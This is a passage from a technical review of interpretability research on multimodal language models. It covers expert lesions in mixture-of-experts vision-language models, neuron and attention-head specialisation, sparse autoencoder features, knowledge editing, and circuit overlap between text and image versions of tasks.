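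The size of this effect is specific to Qwen3-VL. Removing the corresponding dual-use experts everywhere lowered the average score on the five main tests by 13.5 points in Gemma 4 and only 2.8 in Kimi-VL, compared with 37.5 in Qwen3-VL. Kimi-VL has no comparable group of indispensable dual-use experts, although Ge and colleagues describe it as giving "the same picture" as Qwen3-VL. Their description is accurate for its vision-exclusive experts and for its experts as a whole.

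### Silencing every expert

The largest lesion zeroes every routed expert at one type of token. The table shows by how many points this lesion and the smaller ones change average accuracy over the five main tests.

| Experts removed | Where | Qwen3-VL | Kimi-VL | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-exclusive | Image tokens | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.8 |
| Vision-exclusive | Text tokens | −1.0 | +0.8 | −1.0 |
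| Dual-use, high image load | Image tokens | −1.7 | −1.3 | −6.2 |
| Dual-use, high image load | Text tokens | −34.8 | −1.3 | −10.2 |
| Every routed expert | Image tokens | −3.0 | −2.0 | −25.5 |
| Every routed expert | Text tokens | −45.0 | −37.2 | −37.0 |

Silencing all 128 experts in all 48 layers of Qwen3-VL leaves image tokens with no feed-forward processing, so only attention can change their vectors. Even so, the model loses just 3.0 points. Kimi-VL loses 2.0 points, but its two shared experts in each layer keep running because the router does not control them.

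Silencing every expert at text tokens leaves the models unable to answer any kind of question. Qwen3-VL's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a text-only test, falls from 98.5% to 26%. The losses of 45, 37 and 37 points on the image tests therefore don't measure how much vision depends on those experts. The similarity of the three losses also doesn't show that the models depend equally on experts at text tokens, because accuracy on multiple-choice questions cannot fall far below guessing.

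The experts at image tokens matter for reading text in pictures. When Ge and colleagues silenced them all, accuracy on TextVQA, scored from the first token of the answer, fell by 11.7 points in Qwen3-VL, 16.7 in Kimi-VL and 55.0 in Gemma 4. Qwen3-VL also lost 11.7 points on MME-RealWorld-Lite, one of the harder tests that include reading. This loss is hard to see in an average over five tests, but it would matter a great deal in a model that processes receipts or road signs.

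Unlike the other two models, Gemma 4 needs these experts for much more than reading. Without them, it lost 30.8 points on MMVP, 18.3 on POPE and 17.5 on V\*, even though each of its layers has a dense block that still processed every image token. Its vision-exclusive experts, however, were still dispensable.

Gemma 4's loss may be large because it sends image tokens to few experts. Ge and colleagues argue against this explanation using a version of Kimi-VL without its balancing bias. They measured the spread of routing by the effective number of experts per layer, which is the exponential of the routing entropy and equals the number of experts if all receive the same load. It was 31 for Kimi-VL and 35 for Gemma 4, but silencing the experts at image tokens lowered Kimi-VL's score by 3.8 points and Gemma 4's by 25.5. However, the effective numbers are close only in absolute terms, because Kimi-VL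 has 64 experts per layer and Gemma 4 has 128. Kimi-VL therefore uses about half its experts for images, and Gemma 4 about a quarter.

Ge and colleagues do not explain the difference. Gemma 4 also represents an image with at most 280 tokens, while the other two use over a thousand. Each of its image tokens covers more of the picture and might need more processing in the decoder, but none of the lesions tests this.

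### Why so little is lost

Ge and colleagues attribute the harmless lesions to degeneracy, meaning that other experts substitute for the removed ones. They first ruled out two simpler explanations for the vision-exclusive experts in Qwen3-VL.

Ge and colleagues traced 427,000 image tokens back to their patches to check whether the vision-exclusive experts process only empty regions, such as sky and blank walls. On V\*, where each question concerns one small object, patches showing the object went to these experts at 2.7 times the uniform rate, and background patches at 2.3 times. The rate also rose with the amount of detail in a patch, much as it did for the dual-use experts.

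The vision-exclusive experts' outputs were about as large, relative to their inputs, as those of other experts, so they do not seem too weak to matter. On a sample of 2,560 image tokens, the length of a vision-exclusive expert's output averaged 0.175 times that of its input, compared with 0.191 for the dual-use experts and 0.164 for all experts. The vision-exclusive experts' outputs were also somewhat closer in direction to the layer's total output than a typical expert's, and were no more similar to one another than the outputs of arbitrary experts.

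Their outputs are therefore about as strong as is typical for experts processing images. But all experts may have weak effects on image tokens, and Ge and colleagues' measurements do not rule this out because they compared experts only on image tokens. In *MoDES*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared tokens before and after the feed-forward blocks of Kimi-VL and found that the blocks changed image tokens less than text tokens. They attribute the difference to the vectors of image tokens being closer to perpendicular to the blocks' weights, which produces smaller updates.

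Kim (2026), in *Modality-Aware Expert Pruning for MoE-Based Multimodal Large Language Models*, reports a seemingly opposite result. Removing an expert shifted the model's next-token predictions up to 29 times more at image positions than at text positions. However, a model answering a question discards its predictions at image positions, since the next token there is usually another piece of the image. The shift shows that removing an expert changes the image tokens' vectors, but it doesn't show that the answer depends on this change.

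Degeneracy is also hard to establish in Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL. If experts could substitute for one another, silencing all of them at image tokens should do far more harm than silencing a few, but it lowered these models' scores by only 2 or 3 points. For most of the tests, the simpler explanation is that the models hardly need expert processing at image tokens.

The evidence that other experts can substitute for the removed ones is stronger on tests where the experts matter. Ge and colleagues re-routed Qwen3-VL's image tokens away from the 32 experts in each layer that those tokens used most, which handle half of all image routing. TextVQA accuracy did not fall, although silencing all 128 experts in each layer lowered it by more than 10 points. The remaining experts evidently took over, at least on that test. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, the same re-routing lowered the score by 7.5 points, so the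 remaining experts did not fully compensate. In Gemma 4, the dual-use experts handle about 60% of image routing, but re-routing image tokens around them lowered the score by only 6.2 points, compared with 25.5 for silencing all experts.

If the experts contribute so little at image tokens, other parts of the model must supply the visual information, most likely the image encoder and the attention heads, which the lesions leave intact. Tan, Ye and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *DecoMoE* that the transfer of visual information to text tokens largely finishes partway through the decoder. They trained a small network to choose, for each question, a layer after which Qwen3-VL could delete all its image tokens. They also restricted the later layers to fewer experts, and the model still kept 97.91% of its average performance on six tests. Beyond the chosen layer, the experts cannot affect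 the answer through image tokens. This does not explain why the experts in earlier layers are also dispensable.

Image tokens also spread over many experts. In Qwen3-VL, the effective number is 96 of 128 per layer, and Tan and colleagues and *VisMMOE* (2026) both find that the model's text tokens concentrate on fewer experts. Losing one expert is therefore likely to affect a smaller share of image processing than of text processing.

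### Training without images

In people who have been blind from an early age, other senses can take over parts of the brain that would normally process vision, which neuroscientists call cross-modal plasticity. Ge and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Sadato and colleagues, in which reading Braille activated the primary visual cortex of blind people. This plasticity can be a disadvantage if sight returns, because the visual areas have acquired other functions.

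Ge and colleagues tested whether text would take over the vision-exclusive experts in the same way. They continued training Qwen3-VL on written dialogues alone for 1,200 steps, updating the routers and a small set of weights added to every expert. They then trained each version on captioned images for 400 steps and compared it with a control that had skipped the text-only stage.

Seven versions differed in how training balanced the experts. Three used an auxiliary loss with a coefficient of 0, 0.01 or 0.1. Two more used a coefficient of 0.01 and either froze the vision-exclusive experts or blocked tokens from reaching them. The last two used a bias for each expert, as Kimi-VL does, and adjusted it at different speeds.

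The router made little use of the available vision-exclusive experts for text. Before the training, they received 2.7% of text-token selections, compared with 11.8% under uniform routing. The training raised this to 3.1% with no balancing loss, and to 3.6% and 4.5% with the two positive coefficients. The increase was the same when the experts were frozen, so it came from changes in the router's choices.

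The biases had a much larger effect. The slower one raised the vision-exclusive experts' share of text-token selections to 11.3%, close to what uniform routing would give. Their share of image-token selections also rose, from 27% to 59%. This side effect is expected, because a bias trained only on text raises the scores of experts that text neglects, and those higher scores also apply to images.

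Performance on text and vision did not change much. The five versions without a bias predicted held-out text equally well, and the two with a bias did slightly worse, by 0.06 nats per token. After training on captions, all but one version scored within two questions of the control on each of four image tests. The exception, which kept its bias throughout, answered three fewer questions correctly on TextVQA.

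Ge and colleagues conclude that text cannot take over capacity that vision needs if vision never needed it. But their tests could have missed a moderate loss, because each had only 40 questions, making two questions worth 5 points. The text-only stage also covered only about 19 million tokens and left the experts' original weights unchanged. This stage shows that text does not quickly take over idle experts in a finished model, but it is a much weaker test than depriving a model of images while it develops.

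### Load balancing as the cause

If vision hardly needs these experts, something else must explain why they exist. Ge and colleagues propose load balancing, which a router can easily achieve by spreading the many image tokens across experts that text seldom uses.

When Ge and colleagues set Kimi-VL's balancing bias to zero, the eight experts that image tokens used most in each layer went from handling 27% of image routing to 54%. The number of vision-exclusive experts fell from 144 to 53, of which 40 were in the original group and 13 were new.

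No test changed by more than 5 points, which is within the noise for 120 questions. Removing the vision-exclusive experts also did little harm in either version, however the team defined the group. The bias therefore creates most of the specialisation visible in Kimi-VL's routing map, and the model answers questions about as well without the bias.

This shows what the bias does in the finished model, but not how the experts would have developed without balancing, because Kimi-VL was trained with the bias active. The 40 experts that stay vision-exclusive may have specialised because of balancing during training or because of a real difference between images and text. Training the same model from scratch with and without balancing would be a stronger test.

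The evidence for Qwen3-VL is less direct because its developers used an auxiliary loss, which leaves no bias to switch off. Ge and colleagues instead point to a trend in which models that spread image tokens over more experts have a larger proportion of vision-exclusive experts. But they compare only three models and one altered version, and the trend depends on using the absolute number of experts. Relative to its total number of experts, Kimi-VL spreads image tokens more evenly than Qwen3-VL but has a smaller proportion of vision-exclusive experts.

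### Evidence from pruning, skipping and steering

*Lit Up but Not Needed* is a recent preprint that appears to have no independent replication or published reply yet. The closest evidence from other teams comes from work on making these models more efficient. Pruning saves memory by permanently deleting experts, while skipping saves computation by leaving out some of the experts that the router chose for a token.

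MoDES, a method by Huang and colleagues, skips some of the experts the router chooses for each token. It multiplies the router's probability for each chosen expert by a weight for that expert's layer, which reflects how much the model's output changes when the layer's experts do not run. It skips the expert if the product is below a threshold, with separate thresholds for image and text tokens. At an overall skipping rate of 88%, Qwen3-VL kept 97.33% of its average performance on 13 image and video tests.

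MoDES skipped far more experts for image tokens than for text tokens. In a separate experiment on Kimi-VL, reducing the number of experts per image token also lowered performance more slowly than reducing the number per text token. Both results agree with the scoped lesions. Qwen3-VL's uneven losses also agree with them. Its score fell from 85.1% to 78.8% on questions about charts, which usually involve reading, but only from 86.6% to 85.6% on the general test MMBench. However, MoDES also skips experts for text tokens, so the loss on charts may not come from the image side.

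Huang and colleagues also found that experts in early layers matter more than those in late ones. Ge and colleagues lesioned all layers at once, so their results cannot show whether the few points lost at image tokens come mostly from early layers.

Kim's pruning method keeps the experts that most affect text tokens and deletes those that mainly affect image tokens receiving little attention from the text. It can delete half the experts in a model like Qwen3-VL, saving about 27 of 58 gigabytes, and does better on most image tests than methods that ignore modality. Kim also ranked experts by their effect on all image tokens in two datasets and found almost no correlation between the two rankings, compared with a correlation of about 0.5 for text tokens. An expert's importance for images therefore depends heavily on which images researchers use to measure it. This is a further reason to doubt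 that a fixed group of experts is responsible for vision.

Ge and colleagues also removed the 462 experts in Qwen3-VL with the lowest text share, the same number that Marsili and colleagues had counted as strongly image-leaning. No test score changed by more than 2 points. This is consistent with the fine-tuning results of Marsili and colleagues, who chose experts by subject rather than by modality. Training can also make an expert useful for a new task even if removing it from the original model has little effect.

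Other researchers have used the routing map to try to improve reasoning. In *Seeing but Not Thinking*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL the same mathematics problems as text and as clear pictures of that text. It solved 92.8% of the problems as text and between 87.4% and 89.0% as pictures, depending on the visual style. Most of the additional failures were reasoning errors rather than reading errors. Xu and colleagues propose that pictures cause the router to send too few tokens to the experts for mathematics. They located these experts in the middle layers by comparing routing on mathematical and general text.

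Xu and colleagues tested the idea by raising the scores of the experts for the relevant subject. In Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL, they raised each of these scores by half the standard deviation of all the scores in the layer. On MathVerse, a test with geometric figures and graphs, accuracy rose by 1.9 points in Qwen3-VL and 3.2 in Kimi-VL. Giving the same boost to randomly chosen experts lowered accuracy in both models. The choice of experts therefore matters, although Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not strictly established that misrouting causes the errors.

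The boost was not limited to image tokens, so the gain may have come from the tokens in which the model worked out its answer. That would fit the scoped lesions, which showed that Qwen3-VL depends on its experts mainly at text tokens. Boosting the same experts at image tokens alone and at text tokens alone would show whether pictures misdirect the router while the model processes the image or only later, while it reasons in words.

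## Neurons and attention heads that respond to images, to text or to both

Many multimodal models have no experts, so researchers cannot study specialisation by logging a router's choices. Every neuron and attention head in these models processes every token. To find which ones specialise, researchers have to measure how strongly each one responds to different inputs, or how much it contributes to the model's answer.

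### Concept neurons in CLIP

The best-known early examples of multimodal neurons come from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures. One encodes images and the other text, and training brings the vectors of a picture and its caption close together. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied the image encoder by collecting the pictures that activated each neuron most and by generating pictures that activated it even more. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of the comic-book hero Spider-Man and pictures of the written word "spider". OpenAI compared it to the "Halle Berry" neuron in the human brain, which responds to photographs and sketches of the actress and to her written name.

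The image encoder receives only pixels, so the word "spider" reached this neuron as a picture of letters, not as a text token. The finding shows that an image encoder trained on captions can learn to recognise written words and connect them with the things they name. It does not show that a decoder uses the same neurons for image and text tokens.

These neurons also seem to affect how CLIP classifies pictures. One responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and adding dollar signs to a photograph of a dog could make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. This test changes the picture without directly manipulating the neuron, so other neurons that respond to dollar signs may have contributed to the error.

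### A text model's neurons and image features

In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) examined the decoder GPT-J, a 28-layer language model trained only on text. A single linear layer connected it to BEIT, an image encoder trained only on images. The layer's developers had trained it on captioned pictures while keeping both networks frozen, and the combined model could caption photographs.

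The translation into words seems to happen inside GPT-J, not in the linear layer. Schwettmann and colleagues tested whether the linear layer turns each patch of the picture into something close to the vector of a suitable word. They looked up the words in GPT-J's vocabulary nearest to the projected image vectors and rated them with CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to judge how well a text fits a picture. These words scored 19.2, the same as words nearest to random vectors, while GPT-J's captions scored 23.6.

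To find the neurons responsible, they scored each neuron k on the first noun c in the caption:

g(k, c) = Z(k) × ∂y(c)/∂Z(k)

Z(k) is the neuron's activation on the image, and y(c) is the score that GPT-J gives the noun. The product estimates how much the noun's score would drop if the neuron's activation were zero. The researchers then compared the neuron's fixed output vector with the vocabulary to find the words it promotes. One neuron in layer 14 was active on images of horses and promoted words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies". About half of the high-scoring neurons promoted mostly recognisable words, and these words fitted the pictures better than words from neurons selected for other pictures (23.4 against 21.7). Most of the top neurons were in layers 5 to 10.

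Removing the 6,400 highest-scoring neurons, about 1.4% of the total, lowered the probability of the noun by 80% on average. Removing the same number of random neurons from the same layers had little effect.

GPT-J learned the horse neuron's output vector from text, because its weights never changed afterwards. The linear layer can only stretch, rotate and shift BEIT's vectors, but the resulting vectors still activate neurons that promote suitable words. Part of the mechanism that connects images to words therefore comes from training on text. *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, which introduced this kind of model, proposed that a network trained only on text and one trained only on images represent concepts similarly enough for a linear map to connect them.

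The evidence for shared concepts is weaker than the evidence for reused neurons. Training on captions can teach the linear layer to produce any vectors that make GPT-J output the right word, even if they don't resemble the vectors GPT-J computes from text about horses. The experiments also measured which words the neurons promote, and a neuron that promotes "horse" does not necessarily respond to that word in text. Schwettmann and colleagues studied only one model, and developers of most vision-language models continue to train the decoder after attaching the encoder.

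### Scoring neurons by modality

Later work looked for neurons that serve one type of input. One approach counts how often each neuron is active. Researchers had used it to find neurons specific to one language, and *MMNeuron* (2024) extended the idea to multimodal models. For each type of input, the method estimates the probability p that the neuron is active on a token. It rescales these probabilities so that they add up to 1, giving p′, and computes their entropy:

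H = −Σ p′ log₂ p′

With two types of input, a neuron equally active on both has an entropy of 1 bit. If a neuron is active on 30% of image tokens and 1% of text tokens, rescaling these rates to sum to 1 gives 0.97 and 0.03, and the entropy is 0.21 bits. A neuron active on 0.3% and 0.01% of tokens has the same entropy, so researchers also need to set a minimum level of activity. MMNeuron compared different kinds of images, not images with text, so its "domain-specific" neurons respond selectively to particular kinds of images.

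Entropy measures only selectivity. *MINER* (2024) instead gives each neuron importance scores for groups of tokens, combines them across samples and datasets, and selects the neurons with the highest totals for each modality. Masking the selected neurons lowered performance, which shows that they matter to the model. Showing that they are specific to one modality also requires evidence that masking them lowers performance less on the other.

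Another approach, the contribution score, measures how far a neuron pushes the model towards a particular answer. If a is the neuron's activation at the last position before the answer, w is its output vector and u(t) is the vector that the decoder uses to score token t, then

contribution = a × (w · u(t))

Ignoring rescaling, a neuron with an activation of 2 and a product w · u(t) of 0.3 adds 0.6 to the token's score. Unlike Schwettmann and colleagues' gradient score, this measure excludes any effect a neuron has through later layers. It also covers only the last position, which is a text token even when the question is about a picture. A "visual neuron" under this definition helps write the answer to a visual question but may do nothing at the image tokens.

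### One fact, three ways of asking

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, used contribution scores to test whether a model retrieves a fact with the same neurons when the question is only text and when it includes a picture. They asked for each fact in three ways. The text version might be "What is Cher's birth name?" The image version showed a photograph of Cher and asked for the original name of the person in it. The paired version showed the photograph and also named her. For each version, they selected the 50, 100 or 1,000 neurons that contributed most to the answer.

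In InstructBLIP, the text and image sets hardly overlapped, with an overlap of 0.018 for the top 50 neurons and 0.022 for the top 1,000 on a scale from 0 to 1. The image and paired sets had an overlap of about 0.93, so naming Cher made little difference when her photograph was present. In Qwen-VL, the overlap between the text and image sets was about 0.3, and Fu and colleagues also describe it as very low in LLaVA. InstructBLIP's top neurons for text questions were in deeper layers than its top neurons for image questions. In Qwen-VL and LLaVA, the top neurons for all three versions of the questions were mostly in deep layers.

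Fu and colleagues conclude that models keep knowledge about the same person or thing in separate pathways for each modality. But the text version is the only one of the three without a picture, and hundreds of image tokens may change which neurons are active at the last position, whatever the picture shows. Asking the text question alongside an unrelated photograph would test this. If the top neurons then matched the image set, the split would reflect the presence of a picture rather than the way the model recognised Cher.

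The contribution score also sometimes selects neurons that are barely related to the fact. Fu and colleagues asked InstructBLIP which country Angora rabbits come from. The top neuron for the text version of the question promoted country names, but the top neuron for the image version promoted "hole", "golf" and "course". In another case, the correct answer was a kind of warbler, and the top text neuron mainly promoted words beginning with "War", such as "war" and "Ward". That neuron helps to spell the answer and probably holds no knowledge about birds.

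Editing is a more direct test. Fu and colleagues gave the models new, false facts, such as a different common name for a plant, and checked whether the models used them. Their method, DECODE, changes the output vectors of 20 neurons from each of the text and image sets in InstructBLIP, and 40 from each in the other models. It edits one set at a time, using text questions for the text set and image questions for the image set. The table shows the percentage of the time that the edited models gave the new answer.

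| Edit | InstructBLIP, text | InstructBLIP, paired | LLaVA, text | LLaVA, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 98.2 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| SERAC | 28.1 | 99.6 | 26.6 | 99.6 |
| FiNE | 68.3 | 86.5 | 92.7 | 97.0 |
| DECODE, image neurons only | 86.7 | 84.0 | 63.9 | 88.5 |
| DECODE, text neurons only | 88.7 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 25.8 |
| DECODE, both sets | 96.3 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 91.1 |

SERAC, which stores edits in an external memory and uses a classifier to decide when they apply, has the largest gap between text and paired questions. It fails on text questions because the classifier fails, so the gap is poor evidence about the model's neurons. FiNE does edit neurons, and its gap is 18 points in InstructBLIP but only 4 in LLaVA.

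Edits to one set of neurons at a time suggest that the image and text pathways are not fully separate. In InstructBLIP, editing only the image neurons changed the answer to text questions 86.7% of the time, even though the two sets share almost no neurons. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. Editing only LLaVA's text neurons changed the answer to 25.8% of paired questions, so the pathways there appear partly separate.

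Some of the transfer may occur because the edits change the model's outputs in general. Fu and colleagues compared the models' outputs on unrelated questions before and after editing, and the similarity was about 46% when DECODE edited only InstructBLIP's image neurons. An edit this disruptive could change the answer to the text question even if the image and text versions shared no stored knowledge. Fine-tuning worked for both kinds of question but disrupted unrelated outputs even more, with similarities of 20% to 32% in these two models.

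### Scoring heads with Head Pursuit

Attention heads can specialise too. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, looked for heads that handle a particular concept, such as colours or numbers. The method starts from the vectors that a head adds to the residual stream over many inputs. For images, it averages these vectors over the patches of each picture. It then tries to rebuild them out of the vectors that the decoder uses to score words in its vocabulary, in four steps:

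1. Restrict the vocabulary to words for the concept, such as "red" and "blue".
2. Find the word whose vector matches the head's output most strongly across all the inputs.
3. Fit the head's output as well as possible with the words chosen so far, and subtract the result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on what remains, typically 50 times.

The head's score is the share of the variation in its output that the chosen words explain. A head whose output varies mostly along the directions for "red", "blue" and "green" scores high for colours. In Mistral-7B, a text-only model, the same technique, applied using the whole vocabulary, found heads for nationalities, months and numbers.

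Basile and colleagues then multiplied the output of the highest-scoring heads by −1 to suppress the concept, or by 5 to strengthen it. They changed 8, 16 or 32 heads, which is 0.8% to 3.1% of the 1,024 in Mistral-7B. The table shows how changing 16 heads affected captions by LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a vision-language model built on Mistral-7B. Each figure is a percentage of the unaltered model's value. Quality is how closely the captions agree with those written by people.

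| Concept | Words left after × −1 | Quality | Words after × 5 | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 18 | 91 | 139 | 92 |
| Sentiments | 10 | 98 | 497 | 90 |
| Quantity | 10 | 83 | 150 | 93 |

After Basile and colleagues reversed the colour heads, "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" became "A small dachshund wearing a sweater". Reversing random heads in the same layers did not reduce the number of colour words.

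The heads also affected classification. When the team reversed 32 heads chosen for the names of digits, LLaVA's accuracy on handwritten digits fell to 12% of its normal level, compared with 99% for random heads. Reversing heads chosen for digits also lowered accuracy on traffic signs, many of which show numbers. The comparison with random heads was less clear in Qwen2.5-VL, which has fewer heads. Reversing 32 random heads in that model cut accuracy on traffic signs to 38% of normal.

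These heads specialise in a concept, but the experiments don't show whether they also specialise in a modality. Basile and colleagues scored the heads on image patches but changed their output at every token, including the tokens of the model's answer. The model may therefore still recognise a seven but be unable to name it when the output of its digit heads is reversed. For future work, Basile and colleagues suggest changing heads only at image patches, which would be equivalent to the scoped lesion that Ge and colleagues applied to experts.

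The choice of dictionary also limits what the method can find. A head that carries the position or outline of an object in directions unrelated to any word would score low for every concept. Reversing a head also does more than remove its contribution, because it makes the head push against the concept. A large effect therefore shows that the head can influence the output, but the model might have performed well enough with the head switched off.

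### Directions instead of neurons

Some concepts have no dedicated neuron. CLIP can often identify San Francisco in a photograph, but Goh and colleagues could not find a San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the model represents the city as a direction, a particular combination of activity across many neurons.

Researchers look for such directions with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's vectors as sums of a few directions from a long list, often several thousand. Each direction with its activation is called a feature. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained sparse autoencoders on the vectors that CLIP and three other models produce for photographs and captions. They gave each feature a modality score:

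average activation on images / (average activation on images + average activation on text)

The score is 1 for a feature active only on images, 0 for one active only on text and 0.5 for one equally active on both. In all four models, most features scored close to 0 or 1, and these features accounted for almost all of the total activation. By this measure, the models use almost no features for both images and text, even though their training brings matching images and captions together.

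The directions themselves are less divided by modality. Papadimitriou and colleagues used each direction as a classifier, measuring how well a vector's position along it predicts whether the vector came from an image or a text. Many directions did little better than guessing, including directions whose features were active in only one modality.

A feature can be active in only one modality even though its direction represents a concept in both, because the autoencoder sets weak activations to zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cut-off is 0.5, that pictures of surfers score 0.55 on a direction for surfing, and that captions about surfers score 0.45. The feature will be active only on the pictures. But the captions score almost as high, and nearly all other pictures and captions score close to zero, so the direction is of little use for telling images from text.

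An image feature and a text feature can also form a pair. Papadimitriou and colleagues give each pair a bridge score, which is how strongly the two features activate together on matching pictures and captions, multiplied by how closely their directions align. One image feature for surfboards had high bridge scores with a group of text features for related descriptions.

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, argue that the split is more than an effect of the cut-off. They write the vectors of a picture and its caption as

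x = Σ z(i) φ(i)  and  y = Σ z(i) ψ(i)

where z(i) is the strength of concept i in both, and φ(i) and ψ(i) are its directions for images and for text. If the two directions differ and the autoencoder has room for both, they prove that it rebuilds very sparse vectors best by giving each direction its own feature. The same concept then activates one feature for images and another for text.

To test whether the directions differ, they trained separate autoencoders on images and on text and matched features that tended to be active on the same picture-caption pairs. The activations of the image and text features for baseball had a correlation of 0.67, but their directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees. Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually close to 90 degrees apart, so the two baseball directions are related but far from identical.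 The same pattern held across four models, even for the most strongly correlated pairs.

Part of the angle may come from randomness in training the autoencoders. When Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points, the average similarity between matched directions was 0.16, although it was 0.92 for the 512 most active features. Comparing two autoencoders trained only on images would show how large an angle to expect without a difference in modality.

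The two explanations can both be true. If the cut-off causes the split, a better autoencoder could merge the paired features with little harm to the reconstruction. If the directions differ, merging them makes the reconstruction worse, which is why Lee and colleagues keep separate autoencoders and match their features afterwards.

Both studies analysed the vectors that encoders produce, and neither shows how a decoder organises its own directions. Some evidence suggests that encoder features affect what a decoder writes. *SAVERA* cites work by Pach and colleagues in which changing sparse features in an image encoder altered the output of the attached language model.

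## Whether the same task uses the same circuit for text and images

A model's answer depends on many components acting together, so researchers can learn little from single neurons and heads about whether the model follows the same procedure for a picture as for a text. They therefore look for circuits, small sets of components that together reproduce most of a model's performance on a task. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compared the circuits that three models use for text and image versions of the same tasks.

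### Five tasks in two forms

Each prompt consists of the data (text or an image), a question about the data, and the final token, where the model starts its answer. The question has nearly the same wording in the text and image versions, so they differ mainly in the data.

In the counting task, the model receives either a list of words, such as "book tree book cup cup ball tree", or a generated picture of the same objects, and has to count the trees. For arithmetic, the picture shows a calculation in black on a white background. In the ordering task, the model has to name the colour of an object in a row, such as the third from the left in a row of four. For factual recall, it receives the name or a photograph of an athlete, musician or landmark and has to give the sport, instrument or country. Nikankin and colleagues removed photographs that revealed the answer, such as one of a basketball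 player holding a ball. In the sentiment task, the model has to classify a scene as happy, sad or neutral.

The models were Alibaba's Qwen2-VL (7 billion parameters), Mistral's Pixtral (12 billion) and Google's Gemma 3 (12 billion). Qwen2-VL's decoder began as a text-only model, while Gemma 3's decoder was trained on images from the start. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

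| Model and version | Counting | Arithmetic | Ordering | Factual recall | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, text | 79.3 | 99.2 | 86.8 | 73.5 | 97.4 |
| Qwen2-VL, image | 70.9 | 67.6 | 74.2 | 68.1 | 92.6 |
| Pixtral, text | 49.3 | 25.7 | 77.4 | 83.4 | 98.3 |
| Pixtral, image | 66.1 | 22.7 | 80.6 | 45.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma 3, text | 89.3 | 99.0 | 76.1 | 80.7 | 98.7 |
| Gemma 3, image | 73.4 | 87.5 | 46.0 | 66.5 | 92.6 |

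Scores were higher for text in 13 of the 15 comparisons, by an average of 16 points. Nikankin and colleagues asked whether differences between the circuits explain this gap.

### How to find a circuit

A component in this study is one attention head or one neuron at one token position, so the same neuron at two positions counts as two components. The search for a circuit has five steps:

1. Pair each prompt with a counterfactual prompt, which has the same form but a different answer. If the first list contains two trees, the second might contain three.
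2. Define the effect of a component through activation patching. Run the model on the first prompt, replace the component's activation with its value from the counterfactual prompt, and measure the change in the logit difference, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of the counterfactual answer.
3. Estimate this effect for all components at once, because patching them one by one would take too long.
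4. Rank the components by their estimated effects and keep a certain percentage from the top.
5. Test whether the components kept are enough to do the task.

The estimate in step 3 is called attribution patching. If a is a component's activation on the original prompt and a′ its activation on the counterfactual one, then

effect ≈ |(a′ − a) × slope|

where the slope is how fast the logit difference changes as the activation changes. A single backward pass through the model gives the slope for every component. If a neuron's activation is 2.0 on the original prompt and 0.5 on the counterfactual, and the slope is 0.4, the estimated effect is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

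The slope at one point can be close to zero even for a component that matters a great deal, if the logit difference has levelled off at the component's current activation. Nikankin and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients, which average the slope over several inputs between the two prompts. They used five inputs, each a different blend of the two prompts' starting vectors.

Step 5 measures faithfulness, using the quarter of the prompts that the researchers had kept out of the search. They leave the circuit intact and give every other component its counterfactual activation:

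faithfulness = (LD of circuit − LD of nothing) / (LD of full model − LD of nothing)

LD is the logit difference, and "nothing" means that every component has its counterfactual activation. Suppose the right answer's logit is 6 higher than the wrong answer's in the full model, 4 lower with every component replaced, and 4 higher with the circuit alone. Faithfulness is then (4 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.8, or 80%. For each model, task and modality, Nikankin and colleagues chose the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80%. The text circuits contained 7% of all components on average, and the image circuits 15%.

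### How much the circuits overlap

Intersection over union measures the overlap between two circuits. It is the number of components in both, divided by the number in at least one. Since two random circuits would also share some components, Nikankin and colleagues corrected for chance:

corrected overlap = (overlap − chance overlap) / (1 − chance overlap)

The chance overlap comes from random circuits of the same sizes. A raw overlap of 0.20 with a chance overlap of 0.05 gives a score of (0.20 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05), or about 0.16. A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means identical circuits. Neurons far outnumber heads, so the researchers calculated the overlap for each separately and averaged the two.

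The corrected overlap was close to zero at the data tokens, 12% on average at the question tokens and 38% at the final token. Some separation at the data tokens is expected, because words and image patches enter the decoder as very different vectors. The low overlap at the question tokens is more surprising, because those tokens are the same in both versions.

Intersection over union is a strict measure of overlap. If two circuits are the same size, a score of 12% means they share about a fifth of their components, and 38% means they share just over half.

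### Exchanging parts of the circuits

Different components may still do the same job. To test this, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the text circuit's components at the question tokens with the image circuit's question components, and measured how faithfully this hybrid performed the text task. They then made the opposite exchange for the image task and averaged the results. On their scale, 1 is the faithfulness of the original circuit, and 0 is that of a circuit with random components in place of the exchanged part.

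Exchanging the question parts or the parts at the final token made little difference. Exchanging the data parts lowered faithfulness to the level of random components in every task.

The question components of the text and image circuits overlap by only 12% but can replace each other, which is an example of degeneracy. Low overlap is therefore poor evidence that a model solves the two versions of a task in different ways. The image circuit's question components could support the text task only if they carried the relevant information while the model processed text. The overlap may be low because many components carry much the same information, so small differences in their estimated effects decide which ones enter each circuit.

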